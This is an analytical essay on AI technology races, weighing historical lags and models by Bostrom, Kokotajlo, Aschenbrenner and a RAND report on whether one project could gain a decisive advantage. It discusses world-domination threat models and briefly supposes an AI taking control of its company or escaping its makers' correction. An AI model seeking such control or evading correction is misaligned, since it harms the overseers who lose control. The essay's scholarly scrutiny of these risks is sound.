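The table also doesn't quite match this argument, because it lists countries and the argument is about projects. The United States had two satellite projects in 1958, the Army's and the Navy's, which reached orbit about six and a half weeks apart, but the table has one entry for both. In a country with several strong projects, the leader can be only weeks ahead of a domestic rival, even if every foreign rival is years behind.

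### Six cases, two rivals

If the six cases were a random sample of all strategically important races, each lag would have an even chance of being above or below the true median. The probability that all six were on the same side of it would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. We could therefore be about 97 per cent confident that the true median was between the shortest lag, 1 month, and the longest, 60 months. This is very close to Bostrom's own conclusion, and even a perfect sample of six would not justify a more precise one.

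The six cases are not a random sample. All involve the same two countries, and half involve the same rocket. More importantly, Bostrom chose technologies that both superpowers considered important, for military or symbolic reasons, and that both eventually built. Each of these conditions affects the lags.

Both superpowers cared about these technologies, so each had a strong reason to follow the other quickly. The last column of the table of six gaps suggests what might happen without a second superpower. The third country trailed the leader by between 5 and 42 years, with a median of eight and a half. In one race, Britain counts as the third country only because it bought Polaris missiles from the United States. Replacing it with China, the next country to have such a missile, in 1971, leaves the median unchanged. If only one superpower had taken part in these races, its nearest follower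 might well have been most of a decade behind. The gap might also have been smaller, because Britain and France could rely on American protection and would perhaps have hurried without it.

The sample leaves out technologies that nobody hurried to copy. This makes sense for AI if several well-funded projects are already chasing the same goal, because races between determined rivals are then the right comparison. The sample could mislead if the leader finds an approach that the others don't yet take seriously, because the relevant lags would then include the time they take to notice. In the Cold War cases, nobody could fail to notice a nuclear explosion or a satellite passing overhead.

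The requirement that both countries succeeded is harder to defend. The United States landed people on the Moon in July 1969. The Soviet Union had been trying to do the same, but gave up after its Moon rocket failed in all four test launches. No other country has done it since. This race was between the same two rivals and had as much symbolic importance as any in the table. Bostrom mentions the Apollo programme in another endnote to the same chapter as a product of Cold War rivalry. But the Soviet Union never landed anyone, so there is no lag to enter. If we add the case anyway, as a lag longer than all the others, there are seven cases and the median rises from 20 months to 36.

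A table of this kind also leaves out technologies that neither side could get to work. Both countries spent years on nuclear-powered bombers and then abandoned them. In the 2008 debate Hanson complained of a "vast graveyard" of government projects justified by the need to win a technology race, and said that governments overestimate the advantage of being first. Such failures don't change the lags, since neither country succeeded first, but they matter to anyone using the table to judge how often a race produces something worth winning.

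Other cases are missing because their dates are too vague. Bostrom says at least two countries used radar within a couple of years of its introduction, but he could not find the lag in months. Large software projects are also hard to date. This biases the sample towards technologies with a dramatic first test or launch, such as bombs and rockets, and away from those that improve gradually, which AI has so far more closely resembled.

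Bostrom thinks mathematical inventions may be a better comparison for AI, because a follower can use them without building new factories. Mathematicians usually publish their ideas, which leaves hardly any lag. His example of a lag is public-key cryptography. Two of its central ideas are the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap, and RSA, which lets people publish a key for encrypting messages to them while keeping the decrypting key to themselves. Academics discovered the first in 1976 and the second, by Bostrom's dating, in 1978.

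Cryptographers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already found both. James Ellis worked out in 1970 that such a system was possible. Clifford Cocks found what amounts to RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the key exchange in 1974. The academics were about two years behind on the key exchange and about five on RSA, both within the range of Bostrom's six Cold War lags.

This is only one case, but it is a cleaner test of secrecy than the atomic bomb. The academics had no spies inside GCHQ and had seen no demonstration that the problem could be solved. They also didn't know they were in a race, and might have been quicker if they had. The British lead lasted until someone else had the same idea, and turning the idea into software didn't require waiting for uranium or rockets. Britain also seems to have gained very little from its lead, because GCHQ made hardly any practical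 use of the discovery.

The British government did not reveal any of this until 1997. Until then, anyone compiling a list of technology races would have put the American academics first. If another government made a similar discovery and never admitted it, that discovery would be missing from Bostrom's table and everyone else's. There is no way of knowing how many such cases exist or how long their leads have lasted.

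## Whether followers catch up faster than they used to

Bostrom takes China's long monopoly on silk, and similar old cases, as a sign that knowledge now spreads faster than it once did. But silk and the atomic bomb are too different to show a trend. A better test would take one kind of technology and measure the same interval over many decades. Researchers have tried this with commercial products and with weapons. Rival products seem to appear much sooner than they used to, while some weapons seem to take longer to copy.

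### Rival companies

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon their rivals found out what they were doing. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. Rivals would therefore generally know about a three-year project long before the firm had anything to sell.

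These figures describe a single period, so they can't show whether leaks had sped up. They also measure when a rival knows something, which may be well before it can do the same thing. Mansfield had studied the delay between knowing and doing in 1981, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. Across 48 new products, imitators on average needed about 70 per cent of the innovator's time and 65 per cent of its money. At that rate, a rival that learned everything about a five-year project on the day it finished would still need three and a half years to match it.

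*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, used citations to trace how ideas spread through the American economy. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific findings passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology passing between the same firms. Academic science spread faster still. Publication probably explains much of the difference, although a citation delay also includes the time the citing firm spent on its own work.

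*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) provides the best evidence for a long-term trend. It measures the time between the first sale of each of 46 major products in the United States and the arrival of later competitors. The average was almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. The later figure, about 41 months, is between Bostrom's lags for the hydrogen bomb and the atomic bomb.

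Some of this fall may have little to do with how hard the products were to copy. Few firms will hurry to copy a product with hardly any customers, and the American market of 1900 was much smaller and poorer than that of 1980. The last average is also too low if the sample left out products that still had no competitors, since a product that went on sale in 1980 could not show a 33-year wait in an article published in 2001. Still, only a very large correction would cancel a tenfold fall. Agarwal and Gort's findings give Bostrom good support on commercial products, as long as "catching up" means having a competing product on the market, not necessarily one as good.

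### Britain, France and China

If knowledge of the bomb had spread steadily, each new nuclear power should have found the bomb easier to build than the previous one did. These are the dates for the first five.

| Country | First atomic test | Years after the first American test | First successful two-stage hydrogen bomb | Years from atomic to hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | 7.3 |
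| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

Part of each lag came from starting late, as with the Soviet bomb. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), separates that delay from the time the work took by measuring each project from the decision to start it to the first successful test. By his count, Britain started in 1946 and France in 1954, and each took six years. China started in 1955 and took nine. The French lag was twice the British one because France started eight years later.

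Britain took two years longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, by Hymans's dates, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos until the war ended. One of them, William Penney, led the design of the British bomb. Congress stopped the exchange of nuclear secrets in 1946, but Penney and his colleagues still had the knowledge they had brought home. Britain was short of money after the war, and it did not start its first plutonium reactor until October 1950, two years before its bomb test.

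In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb, and Soviet engineers helped to design and equip a plant at Lanzhou for separating uranium-235. In June 1959 the Soviet government told China that it would not send the sample. The next summer it called all its specialists home, and they took many of their drawings with them. China finished the half-equipped plant, put aside a plutonium reactor that was further behind, and tested a uranium bomb four years after the specialists had left.

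The Soviets also gave China short-range missiles to copy, and China launched its first copy in November 1960, but this did not quickly lead to a long-range missile. Bostrom's table dates China's intercontinental missile to 1971, the year of its first test flight, but the missile did not fly its full range until May 1980, almost 23 years after the Soviet R-7.

Britain bought its long-range missiles. In 1960 it cancelled Blue Streak, a missile of its own, and chose an American one called Skybolt, which the Americans then cancelled as well. In December 1962 President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain the submarine-launched Polaris instead. The British built the submarines and warheads, and the first of the submarines went on patrol in June 1968, seven and a half years after the first American Polaris submarine. France developed its own missiles and did not have a missile submarine on patrol until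 January 1972. Buying therefore put Britain three and a half years ahead of France, but only because the leader was willing to sell, and it left Britain unable to make the missile. (The version Britain bought had a range of about 4,600 kilometres, so strictly it falls short of the 5,000 that Bostrom's table requires.)

The hydrogen bomb column is the hardest to fit to any rule. China moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other country and France took the longest, although both knew that three countries had already done it. Chinese physicists began working on the theory around the end of 1960, almost four years before their first atomic test. France made the hydrogen bomb a high priority only in the mid-1960s.

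### The tenth country

Hymans counts ten countries that completed a bomb project. The tenth was North Korea, whose first successful test he dates to 2009 because he regards its 2006 test as a failure. The Soviet Union's first test came four years after the first American one and North Korea's almost 64 years after, so one country's lag could not have been used to predict the other's.

Later followers can also catch up much faster than the first one did. The academics who rediscovered public-key encryption were two to five years behind the British government, but then they published, and other groups could use the idea as soon as the publication reached them by post. The lag between a leader and its nearest follower gives some indication of how long the leader will be alone, but whether ten others soon join them depends on what the second group does with its knowledge and on who else wants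 it.

Hymans found that bomb projects have become slower and less successful. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, six had failed by the time he wrote, Iran's was unresolved, and three had succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Experts had predicted the reverse. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make a bomb.

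The 17-year average is weak evidence by itself because it covers only three countries. South Africa took five years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29, so one of the three was faster than Britain. The success rate is stronger evidence. Hymans says all lists of nuclear projects, including the one he uses, are unreliable, but that other lists show the same trends.

He blames management. Building a bomb takes large numbers of scientists who work carefully and care about the result, and he thinks leaders in states with weak institutions tend to ruin that care and commitment by interfering. Experience with the technology did not make up for bad management. Most of the countries that started after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, which the first three nuclear powers had not.

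Another explanation is that the countries best able to build a bomb had either built one by 1970 or decided not to. *The Nuclear Express*, a history by two former American weapons scientists that Hymans quotes, claims that any well-industrialised society with enough determination could build one in less than three years, and names Germany as an example. Germany has not tried, so the claim may be true. Other countries also obstructed attempts to build a bomb. The main suppliers of nuclear equipment tightened their export rules after India's 1974 test, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Hymans considers treaties, alliances and money as explanations and finds them useful but insufficient. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed, but the bomb itself had certainly not become harder to build.

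### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, make the stronger claim that modern weapons are harder to copy than older ones. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. As parts are added, the number of pairs that might interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of parts. 500 parts make about 125,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 parts make 45 billion. The parts in most pairs don't affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Gilli and Gilli think engineers learn this largely by building and testing, and never write down much of what they learn.

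They test the idea on two rising powers, one of which is Germany. In 1906 Britain commissioned the Dreadnought, a battleship that made all others obsolete. The German navy had known of the idea since 1903 but ignored it, and its chief, Admiral Tirpitz, had obstructed German research on the turbines that such a ship needed. Yet Germany matched the British ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shots and 2.3 per cent of German shots hit their target.

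China wanted to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005, and had advantages Germany never had. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China obtained an older American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. Between 2010 and 2015, China spent about $22 billion on engines. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began. The J-20 was easier to detect from the side and rear than the F-22 was, and its engines could not keep it above the speed of sound without burning extra fuel.

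Gilli and Gilli compare Germany's three to five years with China's twenty, which slightly exaggerates the difference because twenty years is the length of the whole Chinese project. The lag between entries into service was 12 years for the J-20 and about three for the first German ships of the new type. Gilli and Gilli also say that copying saved China only 14 to 20 per cent of the cost of each aircraft, but the figures they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. Even with both corrections, the evidence does not support the idea that stolen designs let a follower catch up quickly.

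The political scientist Robert Farley replied to them in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He accepted their argument about the most advanced weapons but pointed out that many weapons countries want to copy, such as cruise missiles, are much simpler. 2014 testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* supports his point. It lists missiles among the few fields in which Chinese research was already good enough to build modern weapons, and names access to foreign technology, including through espionage, as one of the two main reasons Chinese weapons had improved.

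Farley also objected that the two cases differ because the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth needed new research. Gilli and Gilli answered in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the ship's turbines and gunnery instruments were very new, and that the F-22 improved on earlier stealth aircraft. That is a fair answer, but if the F-22 was the latest in a series, China had to catch up with the whole series. In the 1990s it could build only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, whereas Germany had more than a decade of experience with warships and some of the best armour steel in the world. China started much further back, so the two cases can't show how much of its delay came from complexity alone.

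China has kept catching up since then. In March 2026, the EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 “Fat-Neck” Closes Gap with F-35* reported an upgraded J-20 flying with the WS-15, the powerful engine its designers had long awaited. According to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*, aircraft with this engine are now entering service, though nobody has yet shown that it is reliable. If it is, the lag in fighter engines was about 21 years. The Lowy Institute also describes photographs, the first from December 2024, of two more advanced Chinese fighters. Gilli and Gilli never said that China was bound to fail, and a 21-year catch-up is slow enough to fit their theory.

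Gilli and Gilli quote Michael Horowitz as saying that particular weapons are not hard to copy. He was another of their critics, and he and Pasandideh responded in the journal that had published their article (*Correspondence*, 2019). In his earlier book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz had argued that adopting a new way of fighting takes money and disrupts an armed force, which has to retrain its people, change its plans and perhaps abolish regiments that some of them value. In 1940 France had about as many tanks as Germany, and many of them had thicker armour, but it had spread a large share of them among its infantry. Horowitz later applied this kind of research to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

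An American officer has made a similar complaint about China. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force analysis concluded that China had focused on the technology and missed how American commanders combine stealth aircraft with the rest of their forces. An air force may not be the best judge of its main rival, but it is useful to distinguish having a technology from using it well, because a follower can have the same machine as the leader and still be years from using it as effectively.

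### What makes copying fast or slow

Followers do not catch up faster in every case, so a lag from the 1950s can't simply be shortened to estimate one in the 2020s. How quickly a follower catches up depends on what it has to obtain.

Ideas that can be written down spread fastest, especially when their owner allows it. In the 1910s the Ford Motor Company let writers publish freely about how it ran its factories, and other industries soon had assembly lines. Much of the fall that Agarwal and Gort measured could come from products based on such ideas, in a country where more and more firms had the staff and machines to use what they read.

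Skill spreads more slowly because people who have it must move to the follower, or the follower must acquire it through practice. The United States had this difficulty even with its own technology. In the 1990s it needed more of a material, code-named Fogbank, that it had made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli report that making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. It took this long even though no rival was hiding anything and the country had the same laboratories, laws and language as before.

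Followers need factories, tools and suppliers as well as knowledge. A 2017 estimate for the US Air Force put the cost of resuming F-22 production, which the government had stopped six years earlier, at about $10 billion. Gilli and Gilli treat this as more evidence of lost know-how, but part of that sum must be for factories, tools and suppliers, which a country would have to pay for even if its engineers had forgotten nothing. The Soviet navy had a similar but narrower problem. Its spies had learned how the Americans made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal precisely enough. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought suitable machines from the Japanese firm Toshiba. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although some of the improvement had begun before the machines arrived.

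The propellers also show that help is worth more to a follower that is already close. The Soviet Union gained a great deal from a few machines because it already had shipyards, nuclear submarines and the stolen information. The machines would have been useless to a country with no submarines. Ideas also help a close follower most. By 1967 France had atomic bombs and a team of physicists with several rival schemes for a hydrogen bomb, but the team did not know which to trust. Pierre Billaud, one of the French designers, later wrote that a senior British weapons scientist let them know that autumn which one was right. The French tested it eleven months later.

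## How long a lead would have to be, 2014 to 2026

How much an eleven-month lag matters depends on what the leader can do in that time. Bostrom therefore compared the lag with the length of the takeoff. He expected a single winner if the takeoff was much shorter than the lag, and several if it was much longer. For cases in between, he leaned towards a single winner, because he expected progress to accelerate so steeply after the crossover point that the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

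### The last stretch of the takeoff

It is easy to turn his example of a medium takeoff into a general rule. Suppose that a takeoff lasts T months and reaches its crossover after C months, and that the follower goes through exactly the same stages L months behind the leader. The leader finishes in month T, and the follower reaches its crossover in month L + C. The leader finishes before the follower's crossover if T < L + C, which is the same as

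L > T − C.

The lead must be longer than the time from the crossover to the end of the takeoff. In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts 12 months and the crossover comes after 9, so any lead of more than 3 months is enough, and the leading project is 6 months ahead. The total length of the takeoff doesn't matter, so a ten-year takeoff would also require a lead of more than 3 months if the crossover came 3 months before the end.

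Five of the six Cold War lags are longer than three months. But if the takeoff lasted 20 years and the crossover still came three-quarters of the way through, the last stretch would take 60 months, and none of the six is longer than that.

Nobody knows T or C. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier discussion in Grace's online reading group, includes the complaint that Bostrom never estimated where the crossover would come or how much the effort going into AI would grow. One of the two would have to be unusual for a project to take over the world, since other technologies also attract growing effort and none has let a project do so. Grace also argued that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from outside the leading project, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The follower can use much of the same outside work, so a six-month lead at the start of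 the takeoff may be shorter by the time the leader reaches its crossover.

However, a leader might not need a lead as long as the rule above requires. In the growth model that Bostrom used as an illustration, an AI takes almost 18 months after its crossover to become a thousand times as capable, so the rule would require a lead of that length. But when the leader reached that level, a follower six months behind would be about four times as capable as at its own crossover, and the leader would be about 260 times as capable as the follower. Even a follower one month behind would trail by a factor of 40.

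These huge ratios depend on each doubling taking less time than the last. If growth is exponential, the ratio between the two projects stays constant. With capability doubling every three months, a leader six months ahead is four times as capable as its follower from the start of the takeoff to the end. A fourfold lead might or might not be enough for domination, but it is much less alarming than a 260-fold lead.

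### Thirty years of industrial progress

In August 2019, Kokotajlo challenged a common view that a slow takeoff rules out a single winner. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or one AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage. His argument had four steps.

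1. On several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be worth as much as those 30 years.
3. Leads of that length are common, and an AI project could keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.
4. Leaks and spying will not speed up 10 to 100 times, because they depend on people and institutions that will change much less than the technology.

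For the first step he borrowed the Elo ratings from chess, in which a player 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He also noted that the best naval fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, in the sense that a single ship of the new type could have beaten all the old ones together.

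The third step answers the objection that a winner would have to invent things faster than everyone else combined. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so the leader can be ahead of every rival while producing only a small part of the world's new ideas. He thought investors or a rich parent company could support such a project for about five years even if it sold little. Google's parent company was then supporting DeepMind in this way, while DeepMind lost about a billion dollars a year.

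The 30-year figure is the weakest part of this argument. One reader replied that a German army sent back to 1910 would have run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 could not have supplied it. The reader also mentioned Afghanistan, where the Taliban won politically against the United States with weapons largely left over from the 1980s. Another objected that 30 years might be enough for a great power, which is already a sizeable part of the world, but not for a small project. A project spending a billion dollars a year had about a hundred-thousandth of the world's income, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's resources and ruled the country three years later. That is a fair reply about income, though Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies.

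Kokotajlo's own scenario was also less favourable to the leader than he suggested. The leading company starts a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times faster for six months to match the 30 years in his first step.

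### The retraction of January 2021

None of these objections made Kokotajlo give up the argument, but he found a different mistake himself. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021) that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present position. When everyone speeds up, the same idea lead becomes a shorter clock-time lead.

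Suppose each project gains 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones. The follower needs three years to find as many. If both projects then speed up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, the follower needs only 0.3 years, or less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 3,000 secret ideas.

Faster progress doesn't bring the leader closer to domination, because it shortens the lead required and the leader's actual lead by the same factor. At ten times the speed, the required lead falls from 30 years to 3, but the lead that 300 ideas provide falls from 3 years to 0.3, which is still a tenth of what the leader needs.

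The leader does better if nobody shares anything. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows from 30 metres at 10 metres a second to 90 metres at 30, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, the leading project would keep its three-year lead throughout the takeoff. By the end, that lead would equal 30 years of progress at the old pace, so his original argument would have worked.

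But Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that the leader would get most of its ideas from public research. In his example, the leader finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house. Suppose it starts 300 ideas ahead and gains 1,000 a year, 900 of them public, while the follower gets the same 900 and finds 90 of its own. After a year the leader is 310 ideas ahead, and the follower, at 990 ideas a year, is still less than four months behind. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

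Some readers tried to talk Kokotajlo out of the retraction. One thought the flaw changed only the time margins, and that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but said his reasoning now pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely a takeoff is spread among projects, the more strongly leads shrink by themselves.

Another reader defended the fourth step. If technology speeds up while spies and disloyal employees work at their old pace, a project can build up more secrets before anything leaks. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier periods, but he was unsure whether slower leaks would outweigh the automatic shrinking. Slower leaks protect only the secrets the leader has, so in the example above, even perfect secrecy protects only 100 ideas a year out of 1,000.

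A third reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. He replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky". Even with that change, the original argument would still fail. If domination takes 3,000 ideas that nobody else has, a project with 300 is 2,700 short both before and after the speed-up, and it has to find those itself, faster than its rivals find theirs.

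The leader's share of all research therefore matters most. Kokotajlo still thought it would probably be enough for one corporation to make 30 per cent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he gave no calculation. The other 70 per cent would come from elsewhere, and if the follower could use it too, the lead would shrink for the reason he had just explained, but more slowly than in his 10 per cent example.

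### Countries and companies

In his discussion with Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major power might well pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He did not think a company could do the same by hoarding its inventions.

Christiano's reason was that companies depend on trade. A firm that sells its inventions can spend the money on computers and other firms' technology, so a firm that keeps its inventions to itself soon has less of both. DeepMind could lose money for years because little in the economy yet depended on AI, but once AI was driving growth, firms that sold it would quickly outgrow those that didn't. To have more computing power than all its rivals together, a project would need a large fraction of the world's spending, and Christiano thought it more natural to call such a project a coalition of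 states.

A government can get round this problem by taxing the growing economy and funding a secret project. A company might do so by selling access to a product without revealing how it works, as another reader suggested in 2019, using Google's search engine as the example. Companies that sell access to closed models now do much the same. Christiano's objection is therefore strongest against a firm that sells nothing. Kokotajlo imagined a company using AI to help it gain control of the US government through lobbying and activism, rather than fighting the United States. He thought the AI would probably have gained control of the company first.

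### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar conversion from decades to years in 2024, using the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the two sides were roughly equal in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributed the lopsided result to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, tank sights and aircraft.

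Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, 20 to 30 years of progress would take 2 to 3, so he thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The Gulf War is better evidence than an imaginary battle between the forces of 1939 and 1910, because it happened. It shows that a lead of a few decades can be overwhelming when both sides have similar numbers. But the coalition spent more than five months moving its forces to the region and bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground attack. Its crews were also better trained, and Iraq had few allies and no nuclear weapons. Even then, the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power.

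Aschenbrenner thought that an AI lead could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles and their commanders, and robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. Some of this might be possible, but the factories would first have to build the drones and interceptors. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but it didn't have enough bombs to dominate anyone. An AI company with a design for an interceptor would have the same problem until somebody made it in large numbers. The lead that matters is in deployed weapons, and a rival might close part of it while the leader was still building them.

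His argument also has a gap that Kokotajlo found in his own. A three-year lead would plausibly be worth 30 years if military technology moved ten times faster, but the argument doesn't show that a leader three years ahead today would still be three years ahead by then.

Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead partly because he thought the leader might have to pause for, say, six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could trust its systems. In Bostrom's example, a six-month pause moves the leader's finish from month 12 to month 18, while the follower still reaches its crossover in month 15. The leader then needs a lead of nine months instead of three, but it has only six.

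### A model of lasting leads

The most detailed recent attempt to say when a lead lasts is *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report is about economic competition between two blocs, not conquest. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its early lead sets off feedback that keeps widening the gap, so that the follower cannot realistically restore the balance. Sytsma leaves open whether the richer bloc could turn its wealth into military or political control.

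The model tracks the gap between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the chips and data centres they have to run it on. When chips are plentiful, two equations matter. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, each on a logarithmic scale where zero means that the blocs are equal. Once the initial head start has faded,

rate of change of x = ax + bz

rate of change of z = rx + dz.

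The number a describes what a lead in quality does to itself. It is negative if followers tend to copy better technology, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research. The number d does the same for use, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. The leader also learns from using AI, at strength b, and better AI leads to wider use, at strength r. The gaps close only if

a + d < 0 and ad > br.

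If a and d are both −0.2, for example, either gap on its own would shrink by about 18 per cent a year. But if b and r are both 0.9, br is 0.81 and ad is only 0.04, so the gaps grow. One of Sytsma's main points is that a leader can pull away permanently even if its technology leaks steadily and AI never starts improving itself, as long as use and quality reinforce each other strongly enough.

A shortage of chips can hold the leader back by limiting how much AI it can run. But if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware, it can raise that limit faster than a poorer rival can, and the shortage then protects the leader's position.

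Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing many of the numbers at random from wide ranges because there was little evidence for them. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which the feedback closed the gap, and the percentage in which the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

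| Head start | Gap closes, quick investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, quick investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 24 | 46 | 39 |
| 6 months | 20 | 22 | 53 | 45 |
| 12 months | 21 | 20 | 57 | 46 |
| 24 months | 22 | 20 | 62 | 58 |

A head start eight times as long made hardly any difference to whether the gap closed. If Sytsma is right, there is no single minimum lead to look for, because three months can be enough with strong feedback and two years may be too little without it. But this result follows largely from the model's design. In equations like these, a, b, r and d determine whether a gap grows, and its starting size affects only how large it becomes in a given time.

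The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities either. Every value of a from −0.3 to 0.5 was equally likely, so about five-eighths of the simulations, or roughly 2,500 of the 4,000, assumed that a lead in quality feeds itself. About 78 per cent of these (1,942) ended in extreme dominance, with a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent (82) of the other 1,500 or so. In the remaining simulations where the gap did not close, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

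So nearly everything depends on whether a can be positive, and by how much. To get the upper limit of 0.5, Sytsma supposed that only the leader had automated its AI research, that this made its software improve four times as fast, and that a quarter of the extra speed remained as a lasting gap after copying and leaks. Sytsma assumed a quarter for simplicity, and a tenth would give about 0.2. Kokotajlo changed his mind over a very similar number, the share of progress that the leader keeps to itself. Sytsma cites Kokotajlo's 2019 post as an argument that decisive advantages could emerge gradually, although Kokotajlo had withdrawn the post's central step five years earlier.

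### Technologies that nobody won

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that most technologies have winners. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* he asks who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Edison, Ford and Gates got rich, and some cities became centres of their industries, but the balance of power between countries stayed much the same. Every developed country now has all three technologies.

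Alexander makes an exception for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or doesn't. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber. When the United States built one, its enemies had planes that were slightly worse and slightly easier to detect. A country two years behind in AI would likewise have somewhat worse AI. That might matter if a war came at the wrong time, but the country could steal the technology and catch up.

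Stealth aircraft were also part of the lead that Aschenbrenner credits for the victory over Iraq. Both men could be right, because one advance rarely decides much, but the coalition was ahead in many technologies at once and fought a country that could not develop its own. China would be a very different opponent. Its stealth fighters showed that stealing designs doesn't mean catching up soon.

Some of Alexander's readers thought his examples were races after all. One pointed out that the American lead in cars lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s, a period that included two world wars, and that the German army still relied heavily on horses in the second. Others replied that Germany had less industry and less oil, and would have been short of trucks even if it had invented the car first. A German, Karl Benz, more or less did invent it first, but that gave Germany little advantage without the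 factories and fuel to use cars on a large scale.

Alexander accepts that AI development would be a race if AI could improve itself without limit after passing some threshold. A rival six months ahead might then develop fusion power and starships overnight. But he thinks an AI changing that fast would give its makers no chance to correct it, so they would probably lose control of it. He concludes that people can't consistently call AI an ordinary technology and also insist on winning a race for it.

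His argument works well against people who do both. It is weaker against cases between an ordinary technology and an overnight takeoff, such as Bostrom's 12-month example and those that Kokotajlo and Sytsma consider. In those cases the leader has months or years to find mistakes, and its lead might still grow.

### Rivals that do not wait

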